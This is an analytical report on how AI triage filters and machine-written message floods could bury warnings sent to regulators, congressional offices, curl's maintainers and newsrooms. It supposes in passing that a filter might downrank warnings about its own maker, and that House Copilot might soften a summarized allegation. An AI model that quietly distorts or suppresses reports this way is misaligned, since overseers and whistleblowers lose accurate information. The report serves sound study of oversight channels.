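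Random variation could also look like bias. *Compared to What?* (2026) repeated a medical experiment that changed patients' gender and found that harmless rewording changed the models' answers about as often. Testers would therefore need to try many wordings of each warning, and in some comparisons keep the company's name the same while changing the wording. They should also run identical messages more than once, because a model's answers can vary even at its most predictable setting.

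A filter could pass a name-swap test simply because its scores don't depend on the facts. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of complaints about banks, checks for this by strengthening or weakening the writer's case or multiplying the sums of money by ten. If a triage model gave a warning the same score after the number of injuries rose from 2 to 20, it would not be reassuring that changing the company's name also left the score unchanged.

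The warnings should also vary in strength. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that brand names dominated models' choices between otherwise identical products but stopped mattering once the products differed in quality. A company's name might likewise have little effect when a warning includes complete test logs but decide the outcome when it rests on an anonymous account. Testers should use the office's own system prompt, since a single line identifying the model could change the result.

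The main result should be the share of warnings that reach staff, since a small change in the average score may or may not push messages below the cut-off. If naming the filter's maker in a warning cut that share from 80% to 75%, testers comparing two unrelated groups of warnings would need about 1,100 in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if they compared each warning with a copy in which the name was changed, but the 100 messages of an ordinary planted test would probably still be too few.

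## Floods of machine-written messages and the case for filtering

A filter that plays down warnings about its maker could still leave an office better informed than no filter, because many offices already receive more messages than their staff can read. AI has also made it much cheaper to send them more. *Flooding* is an AI-enabled surge in the number or complexity of messages that strains the office receiving them.

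If an office receives 10,000 messages a week, five of them credible warnings, and has time to read 500, staff who read at random will find about one warning every four weeks. If AI raises the total to 40,000 while the number of warnings stays at five, they will find about one every 16 weeks. Just skimming the subject lines, at three seconds each, would take about 33 hours instead of eight. The share of warnings a filter must catch to beat random reading would fall from 5% to 1.25%.

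Even a mediocre filter is therefore valuable against a flood of ordinary mail. It helps less if the extra messages look like warnings. Suppose the office receives its usual 10,000 messages plus 2,000 false but plausible warnings, and the filter passes 80% of warnings, whether real or false. Staff now receive 2,100 messages, have time to read 500 and find about one real warning a week, down from four. They would still do worse without the filter, since reading at random would find only about one every five weeks.

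### Surges in demand for government services

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looks for floods in 12 countries. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. Ordinary chatbots count as agents under this definition, because most can now use tools such as web search. Which remedies work depends on whether the volume or the complexity of requests has surged. For example, a limit on the number of claims per person wouldn't help a German social court deal with letters that run to more than 4,000 pages.

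The researchers used a language model with web search to list 2,288 services that might be affected, across 13 areas of government. They included a case only if there was a specific way AI could make requests easier to submit, evidence of a matching change in demand, and a government body or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one candidate in 20 qualified, leaving 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Ten involved regulatory complaints and reporting, the category most similar to an engineer's warning.

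In 87% of the cases, language models cheaply produced legally sophisticated text, and people generally handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Credibility probably also becomes harder to judge, because a fluent, well-organized complaint may no longer show that someone put in effort or paid a lawyer.

The study can't establish how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI weren't the cause, many officials and outside sources must have made the same mistake independently. But officials in different countries read similar news about AI, and an agency that wants to charge fees has a reason to blame AI. The count could also be too low, because officials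 can recognize a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a form with short fields.

Language models also did much of the sorting. When deciding whether to keep or remove a case, the first author followed the model's recommendation 98% of the time. The researchers didn't compare the model's performance with a person's, but they checked every case in the final dataset by hand.

Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate and smaller than those of some earlier mass comment campaigns. The more serious cases involved courts and tax valuations, where a successful claim can be worth money and difficult paperwork once discouraged people from filing. Warning a regulator usually earns the sender nothing, so inboxes for warnings may attract fewer machine-written messages than benefits offices do, unless the agency pays rewards.

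In 21 cases, governments responded to flooding by introducing AI tools, and in 14 they added obstacles such as access limits. One tool analyzes sentiment in comments on British local plans. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to an energy consultation by IP address. Blocking an address can also exclude innocent people, because many users of an office network or a privacy service may share it.

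Authorities in Germany and Japan also dismissed consultation responses in batches. Schmitz and colleagues say such measures appear effective, but they didn't measure the results. An official who dismisses a batch may reduce the staff's workload but lose useful information, such as a specific claim that one writer added. Software that groups near-identical letters can lose such claims too.

### Real senders and invented ones

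People who have no wish to obstruct anyone can still produce a flood of messages. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes a dispute over a Sydney go-kart track whose lease was threatened by competing demands for a car park. The operators appealed for help on social media, and their supporters used AI to help produce 3,682 submissions to the City of Sydney. The previous record for a development application, which stood until May 2026, was 800. Surry Hills News' *Hyper Karting in Moore Park Fights To Stay Open After Planning Knock-Back* reports that the track requested a formal review after it was refused an extension.

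The operator boasted that the submissions contained 345,000 words, an average of only 94 each, and would take council staff 45 days to read. At 240 words a minute, one person could read them all in about 24 hours, or three working days. Forty-five days would allow almost six minutes per submission, which is plausible only if staff also had to record and analyze each one. RadicalxChange, an advocacy group that promotes software for public consultation, gives no figure for how many submissions AI helped write, and a popular business might have broken the record without it.

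Almost all the submissions supported the track. If one customer had written that they loved the place but the brakes on their kart had failed, staff counting opinions could easily have recorded the message as another vote in favor and overlooked the warning.

In *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist*, Murray reports that Aldo d'Aponte, a property company's chief executive, pleaded guilty to using AI to create planning objections to the London nightclub Heaven. The letters were attributed to invented neighbors. He received a 12-month conditional discharge and had to pay £85 and a small surcharge. Murray calls the case a first, "or first to be caught".

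A 2020 experiment suggests that officials had trouble telling machine-written messages from human ones even when language models were much weaker. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators, some written by people and others by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Legislators replied to 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones.

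If an office had received equal numbers of each and replied at those rates, humans would have written about 53% of the emails it answered. But a reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the sender was real. Some offices may answer nearly everything, and others may ignore most sincere letters. The experiment shows that legislators treated the two kinds of email similarly, but not that they couldn't tell them apart.

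Current models write far better than GPT-3, so the difference in reply rates would probably be smaller today. Recognizing AI-written text would also be less useful than it was in 2020, because many real people now use AI to write to officials. A perfect detector would flag the go-kart supporters along with the invented neighbors. It would also flag an engineer who used a chatbot to tidy up a warning or hide a writing style that an employer might recognize.

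An office that wants to know whether a sender exists needs evidence from outside the text, such as a phone call or a check of the address. Checking this makes sense for a planning objection, which may carry weight because the writer lives nearby. For a warning about an AI system, it matters more whether the evidence holds up, and an anonymous sender may be able to show that it does without proving who they are.

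### Vulnerability reports at curl

Volunteers and developers maintain curl, free software for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Most people who report security flaws in it have never contacted the project before, and many use pseudonyms. A small team has to find the real flaws among many plausible reports that turn out to be wrong or unimportant.

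At first, the problem was reports of flaws that did not exist. In *Daniel's week*, Daniel Stenberg (2025), curl's founder and still a lead developer, counted six reports in one week of December 2025. He considered two clearly "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-made text, and said one described a real problem. But AI tools had also helped find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication, so a rule against AI-assisted reports would have excluded those too.

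At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports and began taking reports through GitHub instead of HackerOne. The number of reports then fell substantially, though Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wasn't sure how much of the drop was due to the move. In March the project returned to HackerOne without bringing back the rewards.

The reports then became much better and much more numerous. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) dates the start of this "high quality chaos" to around March. By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg later wrote that invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

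Most of these reports still don't describe security flaws. The team confirmed about 15% to 16% as vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of a post Stenberg wrote in April. Another 43% or so were ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The remaining 40% or so were neither, and presumably include duplicates and complaints about behavior that curl's documentation already describes.

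This explains how Stenberg can call the reports typically accurate even though only about one in six describes a vulnerability. AI tools, like human reporters, often find something real but misjudge its importance. In November, for example, a scan by Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a tool for finding flaws in open-source software, produced 45 findings. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected only four. A filter designed to catch fabrications would do little to reduce this kind of workload, because the team needs to know which true reports are serious.

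By summer the maintainers were exhausted. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, except from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg (2026) had announced two weeks in advance in *curl summer of bliss*. One person emailed a report to Stenberg's private address anyway. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) wrote, "I just ignored that email," and didn't mention whether it described a real flaw. This email had reached someone who could act on it, unlike the one that the FDA archived by mistake.

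If one report arrived each day and the spring's confirmation rate held, a month's closure would delay reports of about five real vulnerabilities, most of which would be minor. Stenberg considered the break a success. No emergency came to light, although he acknowledged that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

The project's timing may also have been lucky. On September 15, six weeks after the form reopened, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under narrow conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and released a fix on October 14, two weeks ahead of schedule, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg. If Tong had found the flaw in early July, the public form would have been closed for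 another month.

Under the policy in force since October 26, 2026, people report flaws of low or medium severity on curl's public issue tracker. Only flaws that could be high or critical go through the private HackerOne form, though anyone in doubt can still use it. Stenberg says the team could quickly place more than 90% of past submissions below high severity, so the policy should remove most reports from the private queue. The person who found the flaw first judges its severity, without any automated filter.

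This could go wrong if someone mistook a serious flaw for a minor one and posted it where attackers could read it. Stenberg considers the risk low because reporters almost never understate a problem. Outsiders can also object when the team underrates a public report, so the report has more than one chance of being read carefully.

A regulator could copy only part of this. A good curl report includes a short program that triggers the flaw, so the maintainers can test the claim without trusting the reporter. Stenberg says a reporter's age, experience and employer don't matter. But a regulator without access to an unreleased AI model can't rerun an engineer's tests on it, so it has more reason to care who the engineer is. An engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement also can't safely post the warning in public and wait for others to comment.

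### How friction and filters exclude honest senders

curl's July closure supports the case for filters better than any estimate of their accuracy. Critics of a filter tend to compare it with an attentive reader, but overloaded people may stop accepting messages altogether or dismiss them in batches. A filter that lost one warning in five would be better than either. The closure did have one advantage over a filter, which is that curl announced it. Someone who finds a form closed knows to come back in August, while someone whose message a filter has discarded may wait months for a reply.

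Friction can also increase the number of real warnings that staff find, even if it deters some honest senders. In the office that received 2,000 false warnings a week, staff found about one of the five real ones. If the office adds an identity check that deters 90% of the false senders and 40% of the honest ones, and doesn't affect other mail, three of the five real warnings still arrive each week, along with 200 false ones. Using the same filter and still reading 500 messages, staff then find about 1.8 real warnings a week, nearly twice as many as before.

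If the check deters only 40% of the false senders, the result is about 0.8, slightly worse than with no check. An identity check might well work this badly against an organized campaign, which can spread the cost of false identities over thousands of messages. An engineer who fears being identified might be deterred at once. Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction particularly keeps out poorer and less digitally skilled people, and may not stop hostile ones.

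RadicalxChange proposes that legislators use software to group messages by viewpoint, so that ten thousand letters making the same point would count as one view. The software gives more weight to positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. It would have made the go-kart submissions easy to manage, but it would rank a lone report like the pharmacist's low, so the office would need a separate way to find such reports.

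The flooding study came out in August 2026, before that autumn's surge of public concern about AI, so it can't show whether the surge led to mass messages to officials. RadicalxChange expects AI-written text to reach "the constituent mailbox" next, but its figures for Congress cover a rise in requests for help drafting bills, not constituent mail.

A mass campaign about AI would be especially likely to bury a warning about an AI system. An engineer's email about falsified safety tests would stand out among 3,682 letters about go-karts, but it would share many words with 50,000 letters demanding stricter AI laws. A triage model that sorted by topic would probably group it with them.

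## How legislative offices handle incoming messages

An engineer who wants Congress to act on a warning can write to their representative, their two senators or a committee. Representatives' and senators' offices use mail systems designed to count opinions and send replies. Staff could lose a warning in those systems even before they had AI tools, so the effect of the tools depends partly on how staff were already handling mail.

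### From the web form to the mail report

People usually email a member of Congress through a form on the member's website, and the form often checks where the sender lives. In 2013 and 2014, 107 of the 435 House offices described their mail systems to a researcher. About three-quarters used a form that asked for a full postal code first and turned away anyone from outside the district, which filtered out their messages regardless of content.

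An engineer in San Francisco can't use such a form to warn a representative from another state, even one who leads the committee responsible for AI. The engineer at least sees an error message and knows to try another way. Entering a false address would get past the check, but it could hurt the engineer's credibility. Some staff thought ethics rules barred them from corresponding with non-constituents at all, although the House ethics manual doesn't prohibit a reply.

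Once the form accepts a message, software stores it in the office's correspondence database and can group it with others that share much of its text. A junior employee, usually a legislative correspondent or an intern, then labels it. About 89% of the offices recorded the issue, 64% always recorded the writer's position, and half noted whether the message was unusual or of high quality. The database keeps the original text, but nobody has much reason to look for a warning labeled "AI regulation, in favor." The only record of a phone call is what the person who answered wrote down, and about a fifth of the offices didn't log calls.

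The correspondent then looks for a suitable reply in a library of approved letters. If none fits, someone has to write one. In 58% of the offices, legislative assistants, who specialize in policy areas, researched and drafted new replies. In about two-thirds, the legislative director approved replies before they went out. An unusual warning, such as an engineer's claim about falsified safety tests, might therefore reach a senior person because no stock letter answers it. But a correspondent in a hurry might decide that the standard letter on AI policy is close enough.

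The last step is the *mail report*, a memo for the rest of the office on what people have been writing about. About 92% of the offices produced one, usually every week. Of those that did, half sent it to the member of Congress and 78% sent it to the chief of staff.

Eighty-four offices described what their reports contained. Fourteen gave only totals, such as the number of messages received and answered. Another 29 listed every issue, and 41 listed only the most common ones, typically the top three or five. A single warning about an AI system would at best add one to the count of messages about AI.

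Twenty-one of the 84 offices also attached the text of particular messages at least occasionally, which would give a warning a much better chance of being read. Five said they would attach a message if it was unique, interesting or important, and five if they wanted advice on a sensitive or highly technical one. So at most ten offices, or 12%, gave a reason that would clearly cover the engineer's email. The question was open-ended, so other offices may have done the same without mentioning it.

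### What staff miss without AI

A House office receives far fewer messages than the hypothetical office's 10,000 a week. In 2013 and 2014, offices most commonly reported 1,000 to 1,499 contacts in a normal week, including calls and letters. About a third said a busy week could bring more than 2,500. An estimate for 2020 of 65,000 emails per House office works out to 1,250 a week.

Older totals suggest a much heavier load. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, reported in *Communicating with Congress* (2005) that the House received 23 million letters and emails in 1995 and about 109 million in 2004, or about 4,800 a week for each office. Mail is unlikely to have fallen by three-quarters in the following decade, so the two sets of figures probably measure different things. Staff may have estimated only the messages they had to process, while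 the House total may have included many they never handled.

Staff have estimated that form emails, which advocacy groups write for supporters to send, make up at least two-thirds of incoming messages. The 90% figure in the essay on Schneier on Security is at the high end. If two-thirds of 1,250 weekly emails are form emails, about 420 are not. One person spending two minutes on each could read them all in 14 hours.

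The case for a filter is strong in an office that can read only 5% of its mail, but a House office that can read every individually written email in two working days has little to gain from software that discards some of them. The case is stronger in the Senate, where some offices receive more than 25,000 messages a week. If a third of those were individually written, reading them would take about 280 hours, which is a week of full-time work for seven people.

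A warning that staff read may still never reach anyone able to act on it. The staff who open the mail are mostly junior and have little authority. In the late 2010s, Samantha McDonald, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, surveyed staff from 26 congressional offices and summarized the results in LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*. The staff mainly logged mail as a rough record of public sentiment, with entries such as "Pro/Con H.R. X" for a House bill, and replied to it. They considered most of it irrelevant to policy decisions because the writers were poorly informed, wrote too late or raised matters the member wasn't working on.

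Staff found the databases they used to log messages slow and confusing, and the software restricted what they could record. McDonald concluded that correspondence staff had little incentive to pass information to their policy colleagues if they thought most of it was useless. An intern who had learned to expect nothing useful from the mail could easily read an engineer's warning, log it as a position on a bill and send a form letter. The warning would then be lost even though a person had read it in full.

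The Congressional Management Foundation, in *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress*, cautioned that McDonald surveyed only junior staff, so the findings may not apply to senior advisers. This seriously limits what the survey can show about how Congress makes policy, but it matters less for lost warnings, because junior staff decide whether a message reaches a senior adviser.

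A survey the foundation published in 2011 was more encouraging. About 90% of congressional staff said individually written letters and emails would have at least some influence on a member who was undecided about an issue, and about half said the same of form emails. Staff may, however, prefer to describe their office as responsive. The two surveys are also compatible, because staff could value a good letter and still find most of their mail useless.

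Neither survey asked about warnings. A message with test logs and a named AI model would stand out from most opinion mail, and an intern who recognized its importance could tell someone else in the office. Nobody has measured how often this happens. As a human baseline for Congress, staff in a typical House office can probably read most warnings but may pass on far fewer.

Who wrote the letter can also affect how far it gets. Geras and Crespin, in *Are some constituent communications more likely to receive high-level attention?*, examined the archived 1970s mail of one member of Congress from Oklahoma. People with professional titles, such as the president of a business, were more likely to communicate with senior staff. Junior staff were more likely to answer letters from women and families. One office from fifty years ago can't show how Congress behaves now, but its mail suggests that unaided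 staff, like software, may favor some senders over others. A chief executive's reassuring letter about an AI model might reach a senior adviser when a junior engineer's warning about the same model did not.

Ordinary software failures can be worse than any of this. Ken Ward runs the House's digital service and earlier founded a company that sold correspondence software to House offices. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Ward (2025) told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that a vendor's technical limitations had caused another House member to permanently lose all constituent records. Any warning in that database would have been lost too.

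### How congressional staff use AI

Congressional offices use AI to sort constituent mail, among other jobs, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, an August 2026 Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The story draws on internal policies and interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025, and about half are now in use.

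House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot. Anyone who breaks the AI rules could lose access to the tools, be fired or go to prison, but nobody reporters asked knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined an employee for doing so. A former senior House aide described the practice in one office as "a free-for-all," and most staff didn't know the rules.

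Eight months earlier, Ward had said in written testimony that AI was already helping offices draft form letters, and that future applications "could enhance" the handling of mail by categorizing and sorting it. Each office was still analyzing trends in its mail by hand. Ward thought the technology was ready and that the obstacle was giving new tools secure access to the data.

The two accounts are compatible. Ward was discussing software that connects to an office's correspondence database, but staff can also sort mail with AI by copying a batch of emails into a chatbot and asking it to group them. Copilot also became much more widely available between the two accounts. According to the Committee on House Administration's hearing transcript, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), 150 members' offices had licenses in December 2025, and every office could get them starting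 in January.

The newspaper also gives little evidence about mail. Its detailed examples involve speeches, budgets, reporters' contact details and questions for hearings, and no congressional employee in the story describes sorting mail with AI. The closest example is Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator with no full-time staff who uses AI for constituent email, among many other things. The reporters don't specify whether she uses it to read messages or only to answer them. Some congressional offices probably sort mail with chatbots, but there is no good reason yet to think that most do.

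How legislative offices use AI to handle messages matters as much as how many use it. If staff read each message and then use AI to count topics, the AI can't stop them from seeing a warning. If they read only a chatbot's list of themes, they could easily miss a lone warning. No published figures show which practice is more common, how many messages go unread as a result, or how often the tools put a message in the wrong group.

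Congressional offices vary in how much they use AI. In *Can Congress Use AI?*, Tews (2026) interviewed Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional staff for the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation. Wilson described members who had banned AI from their offices and others whose staff had adopted it fully. The House had approved Anthropic's Claude, but the Senate had not. This variety makes it less likely that every office would lose the same warning. But an engineer usually can't reach every office, because address checks limit most senders to their own representative and senators.

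Following the rule on constituent information would protect a whistleblower but could make the warning less credible, because an employee who removes the sender's name before using a chatbot might also have to remove the employer, job title and project. A careless employee could paste an engineer's complaint about an AI company into that company's own chatbot. The text would pass through the company's systems, possibly with enough detail to identify the sender.

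Using AI to draft replies could also make legislative offices more likely to miss warnings. An unusual message, such as an engineer's warning about AI safety testing, may reach a policy specialist because a junior correspondent doesn't know how to answer it. If a chatbot can draft a fluent answer, the correspondent may no longer ask for help. A senior employee might still approve the reply, but without necessarily seeing the engineer's evidence.

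Many people in and around Congress want more automation in how offices handle messages. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Congressional Hackathon Report* lists recommendations from a public event in September 2024, including AI tools to "categorize and prioritize" both personal messages and campaign emails. Participants also proposed automatic triage of requests for help. They called for controls on bias and more transparency in how AI makes decisions, but they didn't propose testing how many important messages such tools would rank too low.

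If the existing vendors add AI triage, many offices could end up with the same filter. Of the 107 offices that described their systems in 2013 and 2014, 64 used one product, Intranet Quorum. A shared filter that missed an engineer's warning in one district could also miss it when a colleague sent it from another. Ward proposes that the House store constituents' data itself and let each member choose which companies' tools can use it. That would make it easier for offices to use different filters, but it would also remove the main obstacle to using AI filters at all.

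### Casework and Copilot's refusals

Congressional offices treat a request for help differently from an opinion. If someone can't get a benefit payment or a passport, a caseworker opens a case and contacts the federal agency responsible. Roll Call's *Casework strained to a breaking point, report says* describes caseworkers as often the first to notice national emergencies. They documented misconduct at veterans' health facilities in Phoenix in 2014 and spotted the infant formula crisis in 2022. By then the FDA had already received and mishandled a whistleblower's complaints about Abbott, a formula manufacturer, so casework gave officials another way to learn of the problem.

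The House is testing CaseCompass, an AI tool for finding patterns in constituent casework. It removes identifying details from the casework of 14 participating offices, combines it and sorts it by federal agency and type of problem, so staff can see when and where complaints are increasing. In 2026 POPVOX Foundation was still urging the House to finish the tool and extend it to the Senate.

Pooling cases helps most when many people report the same fault. Suppose an AI system used by a benefits agency wrongly rejects one applicant a month in each district. A caseworker who sees one rejection may think it is a clerical error, but 14 offices that pooled their cases would see 14 a month, and the whole House would see 435. Staff could then notice the pattern even if no single message persuaded them that the system was dangerous.

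CaseCompass would do much less for an engineer who is the only person reporting a danger, because the combined records of 14 offices would still contain only one warning. Removing identifying details could also make the warning harder to check, and sorting by federal agency works poorly for a complaint about a private AI company. The engineer might do better to ask for help with an agency, for example by writing that a regulator has ignored a report for three months. A caseworker would then have a reason to contact the regulator, whereas a legislative correspondent might send only a form letter.

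The House's version of Copilot refuses to criticize political parties, politicians or political groups. One employee showed the Post's reporters a response in which it declined to write content attacking either party. This restriction doesn't cover a warning about an AI company's safety tests, but it might come close to covering one that alleges an official helped the company hide the results.

The reported refusals involved requests to write criticism, which is a different task from summarizing a constituent's allegation. Nobody appears to have tested whether Copilot would refuse to summarize such a letter, or would summarize it but soften the accusation. A refusal would do less harm than a softened summary, because the employee would know to read the letter.

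### AI sorting in Brazil's Congress

AI sorting is better documented in Brazil's legislature, where it involves public comments and questions more than private mail. At the December 2025 hearing, Wilson described Ulysses, a set of AI tools that groups and analyzes the public's remarks on bills for policymakers. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, described how the Brazilian Senate invites people to submit questions for committee hearings. AI tools help Senate staff remove duplicates, group similar questions and highlight those relevant to a committee's work.

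The Senate received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023, an average of 84 per hearing, and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024, an average of 157. Reading 157 questions at 20 seconds each takes under an hour, so for an ordinary hearing, staff could check the AI's groupings of questions against the originals. A few popular hearings may have attracted thousands of questions, which would make checking much harder.

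The Brazilian system has one clear advantage over a mail report, which is that senators expect the questions. Noveck said that they call staff to ask for the list when it is late. In the American offices surveyed in 2013 and 2014, half the mail reports never went to the member. A warning on the Brazilian list would therefore probably reach someone with the power to question a company or minister. However, Noveck and Wilson gave no error rates, so their testimony doesn't show how often a question with an important factual claim is lost when it is grouped with similar ones.

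Noveck advised Congress to use AI "to sort and to organize and not to make decisions." That advice is sensible for the risk Noveck was discussing, which is that AI invents facts, but the distinction between sorting and deciding is less useful for lost warnings. When staff have time to read only the first 50 messages, ranking a warning 51st has the same effect as deciding not to show it to them.

### Whether insiders use the general inbox

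Insiders with serious evidence might skip the web form and go straight to committees, lawyers or journalists. If they do, sorting constituent mail has little effect on the warnings that matter most.

The known cases give this objection some support. The Abbott whistleblower worked through a lawyer, and Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI became public through the press. But because of survivorship bias, such cases provide little evidence about people who wrote to their representative, received a form letter and gave up.

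Surveys of the general public can't settle the matter either, since hardly any respondents would have worked at a leading AI company. Still, they suggest what someone without special connections is likely to try first. In *Constituent Engagement Survey Results*, Moses, Neblo and Minozzi (2025) surveyed 1,001 American adults and found that about 22% had contacted or tried to contact a member of Congress in the past year. Half of those had sent an email, 14% had called the Washington office, and 10% had visited an office in person.

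The objection is probably strongest for well-paid employees of AI companies, who can afford lawyers and may know people in Washington. It is weaker for the pharmacist who found the decimal-point error, a contractor who labels training data, or a researcher at a small university. They may know just as much about a particular danger but not know which committee to call.

Committees avoid some of the problems with members' mail. They have no districts, so they do not need to turn people away by postal code, and their staff specialize in particular subjects. A committee can also hold hearings and demand documents. But Noveck told the subcommittee that committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980, so a warning may reach the right experts when they have no time to investigate it.

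A lawyer can telephone a committee's staff, explain the evidence and arrange a meeting, which avoids mail sorting. In the foundation's 2011 survey, 97% of staff said an in-person visit from constituents would influence an undecided member, more than for any kind of letter or email. Lawyers can also advise on confidentiality agreements before an engineer hands over files. Their fees and the delay will deter some people, although some nonprofit groups represent whistleblowers for free.

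The House created an Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds in 2019 to train and advise staff who receive disclosures. The office does not investigate complaints, so an insider still needs a member or committee willing to pursue the complaint. Its training could help a junior staffer recognize an engineer's email as a disclosure and avoid revealing who sent it.

No published account appears to describe AI screening of messages to committees or the whistleblower office, but emails to them presumably pass through a mail gateway and a spam filter. Committees also became eligible for Copilot at the same time as members' offices. A phone call or a meeting avoids all of these filters, but the engineer must know whom to call and be willing to be identified to at least one person.

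An insider with a lawyer can reach Congress without going through a member's inbox. Someone who knows of no other way depends much more on that inbox. That person may not realize that the first attempt has failed, because a form letter thanking them for their views on AI looks like evidence that someone has considered the warning.

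## How newsrooms find tips

An engineer who gets only a form letter from Congress might try a journalist next. Reporters have a stronger incentive than most officials to notice a warning, because an exclusive story can make a career. But they also get a lot of mail from people who want publicity.

### Routes to a reporter

A tip can reach a newsroom in several ways, and some of them avoid commercial mail filters altogether.

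| Route | Commercial mail filter | Another way to lose the tip |
|---|---|---|
| General tips address | Yes | Nobody on the staff takes responsibility for it |
| Reporter's own email | Yes | The reporter deletes it after reading the subject line |
| Tip form on the website | Often | The form's own spam check rejects it |
| Signal | No | The reporter ignores a message from a stranger |
| SecureDrop | No | Staff rarely check for new files |
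| Phone call or meeting | No | The reporter doesn't follow up |

Many tip forms email each submission to the newsroom, so a spam filter still examines it. But the email comes from the newsroom's own website, so the filter can't penalize it for coming from an engineer's new account. Other forms save submissions to a database and avoid the mail system.

Signal is an app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. When a stranger first writes to a reporter on Signal, the reporter can accept or refuse the message. SecureDrop is free software that news organizations run on their own servers to receive documents anonymously. The sender connects through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, uploads the files and gets a code name for collecting replies. Staff then open the files on a computer they keep offline.

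Both tools suit the engineer with encrypted test logs, whose email a spam filter might flag as malicious. But they only help if the engineer knows about them and the newsroom checks them, since a tip could sit unread in SecureDrop as easily as in an archived email folder.

### How many pitches journalists receive

The best recent figures on journalists' mail cover *pitches*, which are story ideas sent mostly by public relations staff. Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* surveyed 1,899 journalists and other media professionals in 19 markets in January and February 2026. Most got more than 50 pitches a week, including calls and social media messages, and 72% said no more than a quarter of the pitches they received were relevant. Cision sells software and services to publicists and recruited respondents from its own databases, so the sample may overrepresent journalists who deal with publicists.

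A second survey, by the public relations platform Muck Rack, had similar results. About 47% of respondents said pitches were seldom or never relevant, according to PR Daily's *Journalists want your help, but say most pitches miss the mark*. Still, 86% of respondents said at least some of their work had begun with a pitch, according to the University of Minnesota's *Pitching journalists with Muck Rack’s The State of Journalism 2026* (2026). For 51%, though, pitches led to only 1–10% of their stories.

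A reporter who gets fifty pitches a week receives far less mail than a congressional office, and could read them all in less than an hour at a minute each. An individual reporter therefore has little need for a triage model, though a shared tips address at a large newspaper may receive far more pitches.

The greater danger is probably that reporters learn to delete messages quickly. In Cision's survey, 82% named irrelevance as a common reason for rejecting a pitch, 16% named excessive length and 8% a lack of contact details. A long technical email from an anonymous engineer might have the last two faults. Journalists may be more patient with a tip than with a pitch, but they first have to recognize that it is a tip, and a reporter who covers AI presumably gets many pitches that mention AI safety.

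About 97% of journalists surveyed chose email as a preferred way to receive pitches, compared with 14% who chose messaging apps such as Signal. Only 17% said tip lines or anonymous submissions were among the sources they relied on most for story ideas, while 45% named social media.

Most respondents to Cision's survey had used generative AI in the past year, for tasks such as brainstorming, research and transcribing interviews. Cision did not report sorting tips as a use, so the survey doesn't show how many newsrooms use a language model to screen tips before a reporter sees them.

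### Tipbot

The Brown Institute's *TipBot* describes a tool for handling news tips, a 2023–24 project by Dana Chiueh and Cheryl Phillips of Stanford University with THE CITY, a nonprofit newsroom in New York. Its makers say newsrooms can use less than 10% of the tips they receive, often because the tips lack important information or because staff have trouble keeping track of them. The tool uses a language model to analyze each tip, and it mainly works by automatically asking the sender for missing details.

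If nearly one tip in ten is usable, a tip line has a much higher share of useful messages than the hypothetical office's mail, in which one message in 2,000 was a credible warning. A newsroom with the staff to read its tips would lose too much by discarding them unread. Whether a tip is usable also depends partly on what the newsroom does after receiving it. If the pharmacist who found the decimal-point error forgot to name the software, a reporter could make the tip worth pursuing by asking a single question.

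A reply also tells the sender that the tip has arrived. But an automated request for a name and employer could scare off an engineer who wants to stay anonymous. If the newsroom then ranked tips as incomplete because their senders hadn't answered, Tipbot could cause the kind of loss it was meant to prevent. The project description gives no test results, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### A test of ranking against journalists' judgment

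Researchers at Northwestern University measured how well language models select news. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) built a program to find stories about how newsrooms use generative AI. They prompted models to extract each example of such use from an article and rate its newsworthiness from 1 to 5, based on timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal.

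Three of the researchers read 20 articles and listed 75 examples. Five OpenAI models, all old by now, then processed the same articles. The best, o3, found 72 of the 75 and added seven that weren't on the list. GPT-4o missed 24. GPT-5, the newest of the five, missed 15 and added 24, so a newsroom can't assume that upgrading its model will improve its filter.

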